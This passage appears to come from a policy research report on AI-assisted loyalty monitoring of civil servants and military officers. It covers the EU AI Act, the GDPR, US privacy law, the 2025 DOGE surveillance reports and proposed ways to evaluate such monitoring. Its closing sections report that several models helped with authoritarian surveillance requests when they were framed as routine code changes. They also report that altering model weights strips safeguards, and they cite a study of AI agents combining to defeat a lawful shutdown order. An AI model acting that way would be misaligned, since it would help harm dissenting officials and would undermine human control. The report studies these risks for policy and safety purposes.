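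In the act's preamble, the legislators cite "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of emotion recognition and name three main shortcomings. The systems have limited reliability, because people who feel the same emotion often show it differently. They lack specificity, because the same expression can have several causes. They also generalise poorly, because a link that holds in one culture or situation may fail in another.

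The Commission cites a 2019 review by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues, *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, which found that people scowl less than 30 per cent of the time when they are angry. As an example, software that treats every scowl as anger might observe an officer at 1,000 moments. She is angry at 50 of them and scowls at 15 of those. She also scowls at 95 of the other 950 moments, because she is concentrating or the sun is in her eyes. The software would be right about only 15 of the 110 scowls, or about 14 per cent.

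Newer software can combine facial expressions with voice and other signals, and may identify emotions more accurately. It would still have to determine the cause of an emotion. A captain who scowls during the president's speech may be angry with the president or with a sergeant.

The legislators also considered emotion recognition intrusive, especially at work, where employees are in a weak position to object. Better accuracy would not remove this reason for the ban.

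### Two gaps: text and national security

The Commission interprets the workplace ban as covering emotions inferred from the way someone types but not from what they write, because text is not biometric data. A tax authority is therefore barred from inferring from the force of an official's keystrokes that she is angry, but the ban does not stop it from using a language model to infer this from her words. This limit is open to challenge, because Article 5(1)(f) does not mention biometric data and the Commission takes the requirement from a definition elsewhere in the act. Article 5(1)(g), which bans inferring political opinions, mentions biometric data explicitly.

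The EU has thus banned the tools that are less useful for monitoring loyalty. Faces are a weak guide to political views, while language models classify openly political statements well. The legislators had some reason for this choice, since unreliable tools harm people who have done nothing, and data-protection law already covers text. But an accurate tool is more dangerous to an official who opposes the ruler.

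Article 5 also prohibits some practices whether or not they use biometric data. One is social scoring, in which a score based on someone's behaviour or personality leads to unjustified treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated setting. This ban might stop a ministry from denying an official promotion because of jokes they posted at 17. Another is predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits. Leaking secrets is a crime in many countries, so this ban could cover software that picks out likely leakers by temperament. It would not cover predictions of stalling, which is usually a disciplinary matter. The act also classes software that monitors employees' behaviour as high-risk and so requires safeguards such as human oversight, but the 2026 amendment postponed these requirements from August 2026 to December 2027.

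The second, wider gap is Article 2(3), which excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. A private contractor that screens officers for a defence ministry is therefore exempt. If the ministry lends the software to a tax office, it has to comply. The act does cover law enforcement. The table applies the two bans to invented cases.

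| What the software does | Whom it watches | Do the bans apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Infers anger from faces | Tax officials | Yes |
| Infers party preference from faces | Tax officials | Yes |
| Infers party preference from emails | Tax officials | No, because text is not biometric data |
| Infers anger from faces | Riot police | Yes, unless the purpose is exclusively national security |
| Infers anger from faces, for defence only | Soldiers | No, because of Article 2(3) |

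The riot police are the difficult case because preventing a police mutiny might count as national security, which the Court of Justice has defined to include preventing activities that could seriously destabilise a country's constitutional structures. A government could use this ground to justify loyalty monitoring whether it feared a coup or was planning one. The court has also held that a state cannot escape EU law just by invoking national security, so somebody who knew about the software could challenge the justification.

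### What data-protection law adds

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, does cover text. Article 9 prohibits processing personal data that reveal political opinions unless an exception applies. In 2022 the Court of Justice held that the article also protects data that reveal sensitive facts indirectly, so it should cover a political score calculated from emails about football. A ministry could seldom rely on the exception for consent, because staff can't freely refuse their employer.

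One GDPR exception covers information that people have clearly made public themselves, which weakens the protection of an official who posts about politics under her own name. Another allows processing under a law that serves a substantial public interest. The GDPR also does not apply to activities outside EU law, such as national security, so its protection of soldiers ends at about the same point as the AI Act's. Proposals to amend the GDPR were still before legislators in July 2026, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

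The European Convention on Human Rights, a separate treaty, has no general exclusion for soldiers or national security. Governments may restrict privacy and free expression for security reasons, but restrictions must have a basis in law and be necessary in a democratic society. In *Vogt v. Germany* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights ruled by ten votes to nine that Germany had violated a teacher's rights by dismissing her for her work in the Communist Party. Such rulings come years after the dismissal, and Turkey's response to the ByLock judgments shows that a government can change little after losing in this court.

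### American limits on watching government staff

The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 prevents most private employers from using lie detectors, including devices that analyse stress in the voice. It exempts federal, state and local governments, so it does not restrict the Pentagon's research on detecting deception.

The Privacy Act of 1974 is more useful to officials. It forbids federal agencies, including the armed forces, to keep records describing how anyone exercises First Amendment rights, which include free speech and assembly. The exceptions are records that a statute expressly authorises, that the person agrees to, or that belong to an authorised law enforcement activity. The rule covers text as well as faces. In 1980 a federal appeals court applied it to a videotape of a meeting at which employees had complained to a personnel officer, even though the agency had not filed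 the tape under anyone's name. But people who sue for damages must show that the agency broke the law intentionally or wilfully, and since 2012 they have also had to prove a financial loss, not just fear of being watched.

Civil-service law restricts what managers do with the information. They may not punish most career employees for their party affiliation, for whistleblowing, or for refusing an order that would require them to break the law. That last rule gives some direct legal protection to refusal as a check on power, although an employee who misjudges whether an order is lawful can still lose the job. The statute does not cover uniformed soldiers, the main intelligence agencies, or some posts that influence policy. In 2025 the Trump administration set out to move about 50,000 more jobs into a category with weaker protection.

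Recent state laws add little protection. New York has required private employers to tell staff about electronic monitoring since 2022, but the requirement does not cover state or local governments as employers. Illinois has restricted discriminatory uses of AI in employment since January 2026, but its law does not protect political opinion. New York's LOADinG Act does cover public employers. According to the Manhattan Institute's *New York's LOADinG Act*, it prevents agencies from transferring their employees' existing duties to automated systems, but legislators repealed its provisions on governing AI before they took effect. The act therefore limits replacing employees with AI but leaves monitoring them mostly unregulated. Such state laws also generally cannot regulate federal agencies.

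### The reports of 2025

In April 2025, Reuters' *Musk's DOGE using AI to snoop on federal workers, sources say* described what would be a clear case of loyalty monitoring. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) was a team associated with Elon Musk and set up to cut federal spending. Two people told Reuters that Trump appointees at the Environmental Protection Agency had told managers that DOGE was using AI to monitor staff communications, including Microsoft Teams. A third person said DOGE was looking for "anti-Trump or anti-Musk language". Reuters could not confirm that anyone had used such a system.

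Reuters reported that DOGE used Musk's chatbot Grok heavily but said it could not establish how. Other outlets were less careful, including the Daily Beast, which wrote in *Musk's DOGE Goons Accused of Using Secret Weapon* that officials had used Grok to find the disloyal.

*Federal Workers Fear Musk's 'Efficiency' Agency Is Using AI to Spy*, by Berg and Gedeon, draws on conversations with more than two dozen federal employees. One said EPA managers gave staff the same warning at a meeting. A manager at an association of state water officials wrote that an AI tool was analysing transcripts of the EPA's calls and meetings, but did not know whether DOGE or the agency was responsible. A State Department employee supplied images of software recording individual keystrokes.

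The EPA denied monitoring or transcribing calls and meetings. It told Reuters that it was looking at AI to improve efficiency but was not using it to make personnel decisions with DOGE. That statement did not answer the question about surveillance. The State Department denied monitoring employees for loyalty, and the White House called Berg and Gedeon's entire report false.

Three organisations have since tried to get the records. EPIC (2025), a privacy group, filed requests with the EPA, the Department of Veterans Affairs and DOGE. Democracy Forward, a legal organisation, sued the State Department and the housing department for withholding documents about AI, including its use in monitoring employees. In March 2026, PEER (2026), which supports public employees who work on the environment, asked the EPA for any reports that scored staff on "ideological neutrality" or "agency alignment". It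 wrote that the EPA had still not explained in detail how its AI systems worked or whether it used them in personnel decisions. No public document has shown that AI scanned anyone's messages for hostility to Trump.

The warnings changed employees' behaviour whether or not the software existed. Staff at the aid agency USAID moved their conversations to Signal and WhatsApp after a senior official appeared in a private group chat, and State Department employees ran water taps to cover their voices. In the rule V > p × L, rumours had raised p, employees' estimate of their chance of being caught.

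In the best-documented case of retaliation at the EPA, which did not require AI, the agency put 139 employees on leave after they signed an open letter in summer 2025 that criticised the administration (Bloomberg Government, *EPA Puts 139 Employees on Leave Who Criticized Leadership*, 2025). A spokeswoman said the agency had no tolerance for officials who unlawfully undermined the administration's agenda. Internal emails reported in Bogardus's *Inside EPA’s Hunt For Employees Who Signed The Dissent Letter* (2025) show that the agency began investigating within hours and searched the signers' computers and email accounts.

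Outsiders can also compile such lists. *Trump ally offered Zeldin dirt on EPA staff* (Bogardus, 2026) describes a March 2025 email in which an analyst at a Trump-aligned think tank offered the EPA's head the names of employees who had voiced criticism. Right-leaning activists had earlier sought staff emails through public records requests. The Privacy Act binds only agencies, so a private group may run released emails through a language model and record every writer's politics. The ban would apply only if the agency then kept the list.

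If the EPA scanned messages as Reuters' sources described, keeping a file on employees who had criticised the president would probably have broken the same ban. The agency could reply that the software only showed alerts and stored nothing. To challenge such a file, an employee would first have to find out that it existed.

In a related case, a successful challenge took 20 months to reach a ruling. Federal workers and their unions sued the Office of Personnel Management in February 2025 for giving DOGE access to records on tens of millions of current, former and would-be employees. A judge ordered temporary protection in June 2025 and ruled in October 2026 that the sharing had been illegal, according to FedScoop's *OPM illegally shared millions of employee records with DOGE, federal judge rules* (2026). By then many of the DOGE staff had left the government, and the judge had not yet decided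 on a remedy. She found no credible explanation for why DOGE needed personal data to modernise the agency, but she did not find that anyone had searched the data for disloyalty.

Another lawsuit depends on whether DOGE's people were employees of the agencies whose data they used, according to Bloomberg Law's *DOGE Data Access Lawsuit Shifts to Fight Over Employment Status* (2026). The Privacy Act lets an agency share records with its own employees if they need them for their work, so an agency that uses its own employees to monitor its staff avoids a dispute over employment status.

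### A loyalty score for officers' emails

Suppose a defence ministry installs software that reads the work emails of 10,000 army officers and scores each officer's loyalty to the head of government. The ministry sends the names of the 200 lowest scorers to the promotion board, which passes them over.

In an EU country, the software would not break Article 5(1)(f) or (g) of the AI Act, because it analyses text rather than biometric data. The ban on social scoring might otherwise apply, but the ministry uses the tool only for defence, so Article 2(3) exempts it from the whole act. The ministry would claim the same exclusion from the GDPR. An officer would have to rely on national law and the European Convention on Human Rights. If the interior ministry bought the same software for its border police, the GDPR and the AI Act could both apply, and the ministry would need a justification beyond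 wanting to know its officers' politics.

In the United States, the Privacy Act would be the main obstacle, because a loyalty score based on political remarks is a record of how an officer uses free speech. The Pentagon might invoke the Act's law enforcement exception by describing the program as a search for offences, since military law makes it a crime for a commissioned officer to use contemptuous words against the president. That would be a poor justification for scoring officers who had only praised a senator from the other party. But judges allow the armed forces to restrict speech more than civilian agencies can, and the civil-service statute would not protect these officers, so they would have a much weaker case than a civilian Pentagon analyst.

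The ministry could also call the result an "insider-risk score". The name alone would not determine whether the score is legal in either system, but an officer who sees only that label may not realise there is anything to challenge.

### If the ruler ignores the law

In *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, Nagawa calls for updating the laws that protect officials. To close the gaps described above, legislators could extend the EU's ban on inferring political opinions to text, at least when the employer is a government. They could also require agencies to tell employees about any score, and could let an independent body inspect military systems that must stay secret.

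One objection to these bans is that a leader who is trying to seize power will ignore them. Turkey's navy began scoring its officers eight weeks after the coup attempt, on its commander's order alone. A ban that takes 20 months to enforce would have come too late to prevent this.

The law can still influence the people who have to build the system. Suppose a ministry orders an engineer to hand over every officer's mailbox. Refusing is worth 8 units to her, and dismissal would be a loss of 50. She would have to refuse openly, so dismissal is certain and she complies. If the order is plainly illegal and she sees a 90 per cent chance that a court will quickly reinstate her, her expected loss falls to 5 and she refuses. If she expects the leader to control the courts soon and puts the chance of reinstatement at 50 per cent, her expected loss is 25 and she complies. Legal protection therefore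 works best early, while officials still expect the courts to remain independent.

A leader who ignores the law can also use whatever data earlier governments lawfully collected. Rules that limit collection or require early deletion could therefore constrain such a leader more than rules about use, because the leader can disregard a ban on reading old emails but cannot read emails that no longer exist.

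## How to measure loyalty monitoring separately from mass surveillance

Legislators who want to restrict loyalty monitoring, and AI developers who do not want to help build it, need to know how well it works. A general score for surveillance capability, such as an index of how many people a government watches and how accurately, could badly mislead them. Suppose a country of 50 million people has 20,000 military officers. Software that watched only these officers would cover 0.04 per cent of the population and hardly change the index, but it would cover nearly everyone with the authority to send troops into the streets or hold them back.

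The two kinds of surveillance also weaken different checks on a ruler. Kulveit and colleagues discuss revolution, the population's last resort, separately from the security forces' ability to withdraw their support. A government can be much better at suppressing one than the other. In Iran, for example, a score based on the cameras that failed to enforce the dress code would not have predicted whether the security forces would keep firing in January 2026.

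### How the two tasks differ

| | Officials and soldiers | General population |
|---|---|---|
| Group size | Thousands to a few million | Up to more than a billion |
| Data the state can compel | Work messages, postings, vetting files, declarations of property | Mainly tax and police files, and whatever companies must hand over |
| Base rate | Very low for plotting a coup, possibly high for refusing to fire on a crowd | Very low for planning violence, possibly high for disliking the ruler |
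| Training and caution | Many have training in secrecy, and some run the monitoring systems | Most have no training |
| Follow-up | Superiors can question, transfer or suspend a suspect | Police usually have to investigate or arrest |
| Cost of an error | The loss of a trained person, and perhaps the anger of armed colleagues | Small for the ruler in one case, but large if it happens to many people |

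Officers are easier to monitor because there are few of them and their records are compulsory, but their training makes them harder to catch. Tests on the general public, such as measuring how well AI can guess a Reddit user's political party, can't show the net effect.

### The same error rate in a population and an officer corps

A false-positive rate of 1 per cent would wrongly flag about 500,000 people in a population of 50 million, but about 200 in a corps of 20,000 officers, few enough for human investigators to examine one by one. Governments do screen groups of tens of millions. Hussain (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, mentions SKYNET, a programme in which the US National Security Agency analysed metadata from 55 million people to estimate who had links to terrorism.

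The table adds some assumptions. The software detects 80 per cent of the people it is looking for, who are one in 10,000 of the population and one in 100 of the officers. An investigator spends ten working days on each flagged person and works 220 days a year.

| | Population | Officer corps |
|---|---|---|
| People watched | 50,000,000 | 20,000 |
| Correctly flagged | 4,000 | 160 |
| Wrongly flagged | 499,950 | 198 |
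| Precision | 0.8% | 45% |
| Investigators needed for one year | about 22,900 | about 16 |

Precision is higher among the officers only because their assumed rate of disloyalty is higher. If just one officer in 10,000 were disloyal, precision would fall to 0.8 per cent for them too. Investigators would still have only about 200 cases, though, so they could check every one even though nearly all the flagged officers would be innocent.

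Monitoring officers takes more investigators per person watched, with one for about 1,200 officers compared with one for about 2,200 members of the public. But the ruler needs only 16 investigators for the officers, and 16 trustworthy people are much easier to find than the 22,900 needed for the public. A state as heavily policed as East Germany could follow up the alerts for both groups, but few states have ever had a secret police of that size.

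A ruler might also skip the investigations and move all 358 flagged officers to posts without troops, which would sideline less than 2 per cent of the corps. No government could quietly do the equivalent to half a million citizens.

### Why one test might be enough

Separate tests for loyalty monitoring and mass surveillance may add little if governments use the same tools for both. For example, a language model that can read citizens' messages can also read those of army officers. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) traced the history of six systems, including American number-plate readers, a welfare-fraud program in Amsterdam and a policing platform in Xinjiang. None was aimed at a state's own staff, but the study found that governments had centralised administrative data and used it for law enforcement and political punishment. A state that has done this can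 look up its officers in the same databases.

Governments also find new uses for systems they already have. Bernard (2026) reports in *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism* that Moscow's metro lets passengers pay by facial recognition, and that police have used the system to identify people from earlier protests and arrest them before the next one. The same search would also identify an off-duty military officer who had joined a protest.

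These examples are good evidence that the two kinds of surveillance grow together, but not that both become useful at the same time. Suppose a state has 100 investigators who can each handle 22 cases a year, or 2,200 in total. If we leave correct flags out of the calculation, they could keep up with software that wrongly flagged up to 11 per cent of the 20,000 officers each year. To keep up with alerts about the whole population of 50 million, they would need a false-positive rate of no more than 0.0044 per cent, which is 2,500 times stricter. A developer who judged the danger only by how well a model could monitor the whole population could therefore conclude that it was useless for surveillance years after it had become good enough to screen an army.

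Evaluators could settle part of this disagreement by testing the same models on both loyalty monitoring and mass surveillance. If the models ranked in the same order on both tasks, one set of test materials would be enough, with a separate danger level for each use.

### Five possible measures

Any system can find every disloyal officer by flagging everybody, so a detection rate is meaningful only at a fixed false-positive rate, such as 1 per cent. An evaluator could measure detection using records from an invented ministry with planted dissenters, or the archives of a fallen regime. The Stasi, for example, held material on soldiers who later deserted, so an evaluator could give a model the files as they stood a month before the desertions and test whether it picks out the deserters. The result would show how many disloyal people a security service could find for a given number of alerts.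 The test would miss people whose disloyalty left no trace in the files, and the model might recognise famous cases from its training data.

This measure requires testing the software on many loyal people. If it flags none of 100 loyal people, its true false-positive rate could still be about 3 per cent, which would mean 600 innocent officers flagged in the corps of 20,000. The evaluator also has to specify a period. If software wrongly flags 1 per cent of loyal officers each month, and its errors are independent from month to month, it will flag about 11 per cent of them at least once in a year.

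Warning time, the interval between an alert and the act, determines whether a ruler can replace someone before they act. Evaluators could measure it on any dated records, such as those of past desertions and leaks. Averaging it over the plotters caught would be misleading, because the average ignores those missed. If one system catches two plotters in ten, 60 days ahead, and another catches eight in ten, five days ahead, the first looks 12 times better. It would be more useful to report the share each system catches at least a day ahead (20 per cent for the first, 80 for the second) and at least a month ahead (20 per cent and none). But neither figure would cover officers like Colonel Cho, who had nothing to refuse until the order came.

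Staff hours per person watched would be the most direct measure of whether AI reduces the work of loyalty monitoring. Researchers could time investigators working through the same alerts with and without a model's help. One historical baseline is the Stasi's department for the army, which had one post for every 135 people. At 1,540 working hours per post a year, it spent about 11 hours a year on each person, not counting its informers' time. The ten-day investigations in the example above come to about an hour and a quarter per officer. A ministry can reduce the hours by punishing people without checking the alerts, so this figure is useful only alongside the error rates.

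Most existing data come from people who had no reason to hide, so evaluators also need a test on people who know that software is monitoring them. Researchers could divide volunteers into groups, give some of them a secret aim, such as leaking a document, and have everyone exchange ordinary work messages for a month. Half the groups would know that a model was reading the messages, and the volunteers with a secret aim would earn a bonus if it failed to identify them. The difference in detection rates between the groups that knew and those that didn't would show how much caution helps people avoid detection. The test would probably understate how well a frightened professional can hide, since volunteers risk only a bonus and have only a month to learn.

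*Occluded Oculus* (2026), a paper on disguising one's writing style, argues that constant monitoring can also stifle dissent. A lower detection rate in that test would therefore not always make monitoring less useful to a ruler. Researchers should record what the volunteers stopped saying as well as how many of them the model caught.

Laboratory coordination games could measure how monitoring affects refusal. In one possible design, ten players each receive $20 and an order to take money from a charity. The order fails if at least three refuse, and anyone who refuses may lose the $20. The players chat beforehand. In some groups, nobody reads the chat. In others, software scans it and removes the player it rates most likely to refuse. In the rest, players are falsely told that software is scanning the chat. Comparing the groups would show whether monitoring stops refusals from spreading, and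 how much of the effect comes from players' belief alone that they are being monitored.

Such experiments need many players, because players influence one another's decisions to refuse, so each group counts as only one observation. 300 players make only 30 groups. If the order failed in 10 of 15 unmonitored groups and 5 of 15 monitored ones, a gap at least that large would still arise about one time in seven if monitoring had no effect. The stakes are also tiny. A student who gives up $20 to protect a charity may still obey an order when refusing means prison.

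### Whether models agree to help

A ministry with few programmers may need a commercial model to build its screening system, so it also matters how often models agree to help. Most published evidence concerns requests broader than loyalty monitoring. In March 2026, Hall's *The Dictatorship Eval* tested five leading models on 138 authoritarian scenarios. One kind of scenario, in which a company searches its user data for critics and targets them, resembles loyalty monitoring. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, while Grok 4 went along with half of them and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80 per cent.

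When Hall disguised the request as a routine code change, all five models complied almost every time, even though the code made its authoritarian purpose obvious. For example, GPT-5.4 fixed a bug in a social credit database. This is the more worrying result for loyalty monitoring, because much of the work is joining databases and fixing bugs.

Hussain tested ChatGPT's public website between March and May 2026 and got substantive help with 33 of 55 plainly worded surveillance requests. The figure depends heavily on which requests are chosen, and Hussain warns against treating it as a general rate. A chatbot may also agree to help without being able to do it well. In *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025), the chatbot Copilot readily suggested monitoring private communications indiscriminately, but its other ideas about surveillance were too generic to be much use.

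AI models may be more willing to help against a few people than against many. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau et al., 2026) tested 24 American and Chinese models on requests for help taking power from others. The models declined 41.3 per cent of requests when a whole society would lose power, but only 13.8 per cent when one person would. A request to sideline a single general might therefore succeed more often than a request to spy on a nation. However, the requests named no method, so none asked for surveillance, and the models declined power-shifting requests set in government more often than average.

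A test for loyalty monitoring would also have to include requests with an innocent explanation. *SocialHarmBench* (Pandey, Le and colleagues, 2025) contains 585 harmful political requests, 98 of them about surveillance, but leaves out any that could plausibly be benign. That makes the answers easier to score, but the same rule would exclude the most realistic requests from a loyalty monitoring test, because a ministry can describe almost any loyalty screening as protection against spies.

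Evaluators could instead write each request in four versions. The software would search either soldiers' messages or the public's, looking either for people who copy secret files or for people who criticise the president. If a model refused to search the public's messages for critics but agreed to search soldiers' messages for them, its developer would have found the most important gap in its refusals. A model that refused all four versions could not help an army find a real spy.

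Developers' published principles leave room for such a gap. According to Martorell and colleagues, Anthropic says its models should not help concentrate power illegitimately, and OpenAI says its models should not erode civic participation. A developer still has to decide whether an army that screens its officers is doing either of these or just carrying out background checks. Hall recalls that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, drew red lines around mass surveillance and autonomous weapons in a dispute with the US government. Software that scores officers' emails is neither, so a company could respect both lines and still supply it. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write in *Claude's Constitution* that Anthropic's description of its intended values for Claude directly shapes the model's behaviour. Evaluators could check whether that holds when the people being monitored work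 for the state.

Refusals by commercial models offer limited protection because a government can instead download a model and alter it. Pandey and colleagues found that tampering with the numerical weights of downloadable models almost always overcame their safeguards.

### What evaluators measured in 2025 and 2026

None of the evaluations in these works measures how well a model can identify disloyal officials or soldiers. Hall, Martorell and colleagues, and Pandey and colleagues all test whether models agree to help. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and Neudert, 2026) tests whether 17 models will assist authoritarian states' propaganda campaigns abroad. *AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) tests whether models express authoritarian attitudes, and finds that a simple instruction made 15 of 17 express more of them. A model could score perfectly on all of these tests and still be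 excellent at finding disloyal officers for someone who had removed its safeguards.

In *Compute-Sovereignty Capture*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) worked out by hand which combinations of five imaginary AI agents could defeat a lawful order to shut down a military computing job. No agent could do it alone, but 10 of the 31 possible combinations could. The same method could find the smallest number of officers whose refusal would block an unlawful command, but it could not predict whether those officers would refuse.

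AI companies test for other dangers before they release a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 cover chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research and influence campaigns, among other subjects. Neither has a heading for finding disloyal staff.

The later card's test of influence campaigns shows how a company might run such a test. Anthropic used a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards to measure what the model could do without refusals lowering the score. The score fell in a range the company associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. But Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test no longer seemed hard enough and the targets were simulated people. A loyalty test with simulated officers would have the second problem too.

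This gap probably reflects how researchers have described the danger. Davidson and colleagues warn that AI could replace staff, that AI systems could have secret loyalties, and that a few people could gain exclusive access to powerful AI. An evaluator who worked through those dangers would not think to test how well AI can monitor the staff who remain. A security agency could also have tested this capability without publishing the results. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that privileged access to AI inside a company could concentrate power without anyone outside noticing.

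### When a good benchmark improves the tool

A realistic benchmark for loyalty monitoring would consist of messages and records labeled to show who turned out to be disloyal. A ministry could train its software on this material or use the published scores to choose which model to buy. Tests of willingness carry less of this danger because they contain requests rather than answers. They can also help directly. Hall posted all of his scenarios online, and his newsletter, Free Systems, reports that Anthropic now uses them to train and evaluate its models. But once a company has trained on a test, a high score may show only that the model learned those scenarios, so Hall wants to keep new ones secret.

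Invented data would protect real people and give a ministry little to learn from. But if invented officers do not behave like real ones, the evaluator also learns little about real officers. More realistic data would improve the measurement, but a ministry could also learn more from it. *InfoOps Bench* keeps its test current by adding claims from real propaganda every week, which is impossible with mutinies because they are so rare.

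Restricted release is probably better for realistic data. An evaluator could keep the records on its own computers, run each model there, and publish only whether it exceeded a danger level, without ranking the models. Outsiders couldn't then check the labels or look for mistakes, so at least two independent groups should have access. Leaving the only copy with a government would be unwise, because it might want the tool for itself.

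Evaluators could also use proxy tasks, which require similar skills but are less useful to a ruler. They might test whether a model can predict who will resign from a company, or link two sets of anonymous messages about hobbies to the same writer. The results are easy to check. Poor scores on both would be mildly reassuring, but good scores would not show that the model could find people who would refuse an order.

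Caution about publishing a benchmark probably matters most for smaller governments, or factions inside them, which may have the personnel files but lack the expertise to tell whether their software works. A public benchmark would supply that expertise. Caution may achieve little against large states with capable security services, since a government with real bank and phone records, like those Turkey's navy collected, can build a more realistic test than any university.

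The coordination games carry a different risk because they require no data on disloyal people. If players refused as rarely under fake monitoring as under real monitoring, rulers who read the published result would learn that they could bluff instead of paying for the software.
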